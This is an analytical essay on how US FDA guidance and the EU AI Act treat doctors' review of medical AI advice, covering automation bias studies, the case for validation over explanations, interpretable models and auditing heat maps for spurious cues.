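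Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition because, in the FDA's view, the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. A sepsis alarm therefore counts as a device. The FDA also warns that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent. That is plausible, but having time is not enough to prevent the bias. In the 2021 X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, even the radiologists accepted half of the wrong advice, though nobody was treating an emergency.

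### The 2026 revision

The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA did not ask for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

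National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, a change directly relevant to the doctor's check. The agency still thinks such software fails the third condition, but it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In one of the FDA's examples, software may give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

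Software that mistakes lymphoma for eczema will often also rate lymphoma as improbable, so the error makes a single answer look appropriate. Still, requiring a list might not be safer. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists were much more likely to follow a wrong first diagnosis when they were given a list of five diagnoses than when they were given a standard answer.

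### Who can review the basis?

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language who the software is for, what information it uses, and how they developed and tested it. The software should also give the doctor relevant details about the individual patient and identify any missing data.

Two programs in the FDA's examples fall short because they give the doctor too little information. One suggests follow-up after a mammogram but doesn't show which parts of the record it used, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which variables mattered most. Another ranks treatments for depression using published studies but neither provides the full studies nor identifies the ones that best match the patient.

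A family doctor could make good use of some of this information. If the software reports that it didn't know how long the rash has lasted, the doctor can supply that. But judging whether a test was independent takes some statistical training, and judging whether a study applies to this patient takes knowledge of the disease.

The FDA does recognise that the intended user must be able to understand the basis for a recommendation. Its examples of acceptable software assume that the professional has "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or studies behind it. But developers may need to test whether users understand the basis only "in some cases", so they can often assume that users do.

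The definition of a health care professional is also broad, covering anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, including dentists, pharmacists and physical therapists as well as physicians. Software for patients doesn't qualify. The law therefore separates professionals from patients but not specialists from other physicians, although the X-ray experiment found a large difference between those two groups of physicians.

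A non-specialist can meet the FDA's test in the sense of reading the guideline and understanding what it recommends, but may still be unable to tell when the software has applied it to the wrong disease. The test concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a product could pass even if its users accepted most of its wrong advice.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, takes a different approach. It doesn't exempt software because a doctor can review it, but adds duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, contains four provisions that matter here:

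- Article 13 requires makers to design systems that are transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it.
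- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.
- Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in certain decisions that affect them, and of the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles requires a heat map or written reasons for each diagnosis. Article 13 mentions a system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable".

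An AI medical device is high-risk if the EU's device rules require an outside body to assess it. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, this covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, including software for diagnostic imaging. Some low-risk devices that makers may certify themselves can fall outside this category.

The right to an explanation is much narrower. Article 86 applies only to uses on a separate list, which includes emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public health services, but not diagnosis in general. A patient whom an AI ranked low in an emergency queue could therefore ask for an explanation, but if a diagnostic device missed someone's lymphoma, that person generally could not, at least under this article.

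Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, and those for the separate list from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national systems of assessment. Article 86 formally took effect in August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk have not yet taken effect, so the article probably has little practical force before December 2027.

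Medical devices may never face all of these duties. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe writes that it wanted device law to be the only route for medical AI and did not get this. But the amended Act lets the European Commission limit duties where device law already gives equal or better protection. This power covers Articles 13 and 14, but not Article 26. The Commission has also proposed a revision of device law that, according to Taylor Wessing, would leave the AI Act only a limited role for medical devices.

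### What the EU rules assume about the doctor

Article 14 deals mainly with understanding the system and having the power to override it. A family doctor could meet both requirements after some training and still not know what early lymphoma looks like.

Article 26 comes closer to the problem because it requires competence, but its effect depends on what the doctor must be competent to do. Any family doctor is competent to see a patient with a rash, though few are competent to recognise a wrong diagnosis of lymphoma from a photograph. If the article requires doctors to be able to catch such errors, a clinic would need to give family doctors access to a dermatologist, which could count as the "support" that the article also requires. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the Act normally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before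 anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for diagnosis.

The July amendment also softened the duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. This seems a step in the wrong direction, since many clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did not know that AI models could be systematically biased.

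Article 9 requires makers to reduce the remaining risks to an acceptable level and to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of users. A maker can estimate how much the doctor's check reduces those risks. Suppose an AI is wrong for 100 of every 1,000 patients, and its maker assumes that doctors will catch 80 of those errors. That would leave 20 errors uncaught. If doctors rejected wrong advice only 38% of the time, as the non-specialists in the 2021 X-ray experiment did, 62 would remain. The figure for another product might be better or worse, and the maker can find out only by testing doctors like those who will use it.

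### Validation instead of explanation

Some researchers think regulators should not require explanations. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) review the available explanation techniques and describe how their failures can mislead people making decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, both internal (on new patients from the place where the developers trained the system) and external (on patients from elsewhere).

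Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They object mainly to explanations that developers add to a black box, a model whose workings people can't follow. Such explanations give doctors what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model, according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

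The experiments since then mostly support the case against relying on explanations for single decisions. There is less direct evidence that validation protects patients better, because none of the experiments described here compared validation with explanations as safety rules. But validation can reveal errors that no explanation would. For example, testing a chest X-ray network on Stanford's patients showed that it missed nearly all their pulmonary oedema.

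Validation also supplies the accuracy figure used in the break-even formula, but for rare diseases this figure can be very uncertain. If a system recognises 16 of 20 lymphomas in a test, its true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. With 160 of 200, the range narrows to 74% to 85%, but few hospitals could find 200 such patients. Validating the AI on its own also doesn't show what happens when a family doctor uses it.

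*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper co-written by Ghassemi, restates the case more generally. It calls for qualified experts to verify AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify systems on that basis. This would suit non-specialists, because people with the necessary knowledge would check the system before it reached a family doctor.

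Part of the paper's argument is that an explanation added to a black box must be either unfaithful to the model or of unknown faithfulness. Such an explanation usually comes from a simpler model or from estimates of which inputs mattered. If it matched the original model completely, it would be just as good as the model itself, and the model would no longer be a black box.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because a statement can leave out most of what a model does and still be true. "The ruler raised the lymphoma score" is incomplete, but a doctor would find it very useful. The argument does show why a doctor can't be reassured when an explanation gives no warning, since the error may lie in what the explanation left out.

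### Consent, contestation and accountability

Defenders answer that explanations have purposes besides catching errors. Patients need them to understand a recommendation before consenting to it and to challenge a decision that seems wrong, and hospitals need them to establish what happened after a mistake.

There is a strong case for explaining AI decisions so that patients can contest them, because patients often know relevant facts that the system lacks. Suppose an AI ranks a patient low in an emergency queue partly because the record wrongly says that the chest pain has stopped. If the hospital explains that this was a main reason, the patient can correct the record without knowing any medicine.

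To give informed consent, a patient deciding on a biopsy probably needs to know the chance of cancer and the risks of waiting more than how the model reached its answer. A persuasive explanation that misrepresents the model's reasoning could even make the consent less informed. Hospitals should still tell patients that an AI contributed to the recommendation and how often the AI is wrong, but they can get that error rate from validation, without explanations.

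Explanations can help establish who is responsible for an error if they accurately reflect how the AI reached its answer. An investigator who learns that a ruler in the image caused a wrong diagnosis can trace the fault to the training data. But explanations could also shift blame unfairly onto the doctor. The AI's maker might argue that the doctor saw the explanation and should have noticed the mistake, even if most doctors would have missed it.

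### Models that are interpretable from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She also disputes the common assumption that such models must be less accurate. Afroogh and colleagues exclude these models from their criticism and consider building them a better aim than explaining black boxes.

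Her case is strongest for scores based on a few known facts, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and smoking. A doctor can check each input, and experts can inspect the formula once for everyone. With photographs, a concept bottleneck model has an understandable final step, but the part that detects wrinkling is usually a black box, and a family doctor still can't check its output.

Some defenders go further and argue that a less accurate but interpretable model could be better for patients, because doctors would use it more wisely. This is possible and testable. If a black box is right for 85 of 100 patients and an interpretable model for 80, doctors would have to correct at least five more errors with the interpretable model, after subtracting any right answers they changed to wrong ones. In the three-phase melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, showing dermatologists the findings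 behind each diagnosis barely changed their accuracy, which gives little reason to expect such an improvement.

Procedural fairness, like safety, can be a reason to accept lower accuracy. The journalist Pearson reports that Babic and colleagues would sometimes accept it for this reason, though they conclude that requiring explainable AI seldom helps doctors understand the AI.

### Checking one patient or auditing a model

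Explanations that are too unreliable for a single patient can still be useful to someone who examines many of them. MIT News reports a similar distinction in a study that Ghassemi co-authored: current techniques can broadly describe how a system works, but they are unreliable for individual decisions.

The ruler example shows why it matters how many heat maps someone sees. Suppose one model in ten relies on rulers, and its heat maps highlight the ruler in 30% of photographs that contain one, while a sound model's heat maps do so by accident in 10%. A doctor who sees one highlighted ruler should raise the probability that the model is faulty from 10% to only 25%. An auditor who looks at 200 photographs with rulers would expect about 60 highlighted rulers from a faulty model and 20 from a sound one. Chance would rarely shift either count by more than 13, so the auditor could easily tell which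 kind of model it was.

This works only if the accidental highlights differ between the two models. If the heat maps tend to mark any sharp edge, a sound model might also highlight 60 rulers, and looking at more photographs wouldn't help. The auditor should therefore test the suspicion by cropping the ruler out of each photograph and rerunning the model. If many diagnoses change from lymphoma to eczema, and cropping out an equally large piece of plain background has no such effect, the model relies on the ruler, whatever the heat maps showed.

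In such an audit, the explanation only has to suggest what to test. It may fail even at that, since participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues could not find a spurious cue that nobody had warned them about. Auditors also need to compare accuracy across hospitals, cameras and groups of patients, which can reveal a problem before anyone guesses its cause.

Once someone finds a fault, the maker can retrain the model and, until that is done, tell users how to avoid the fault, for example by keeping rulers out of the picture. A family doctor can follow that instruction without knowing anything about lymphoma.
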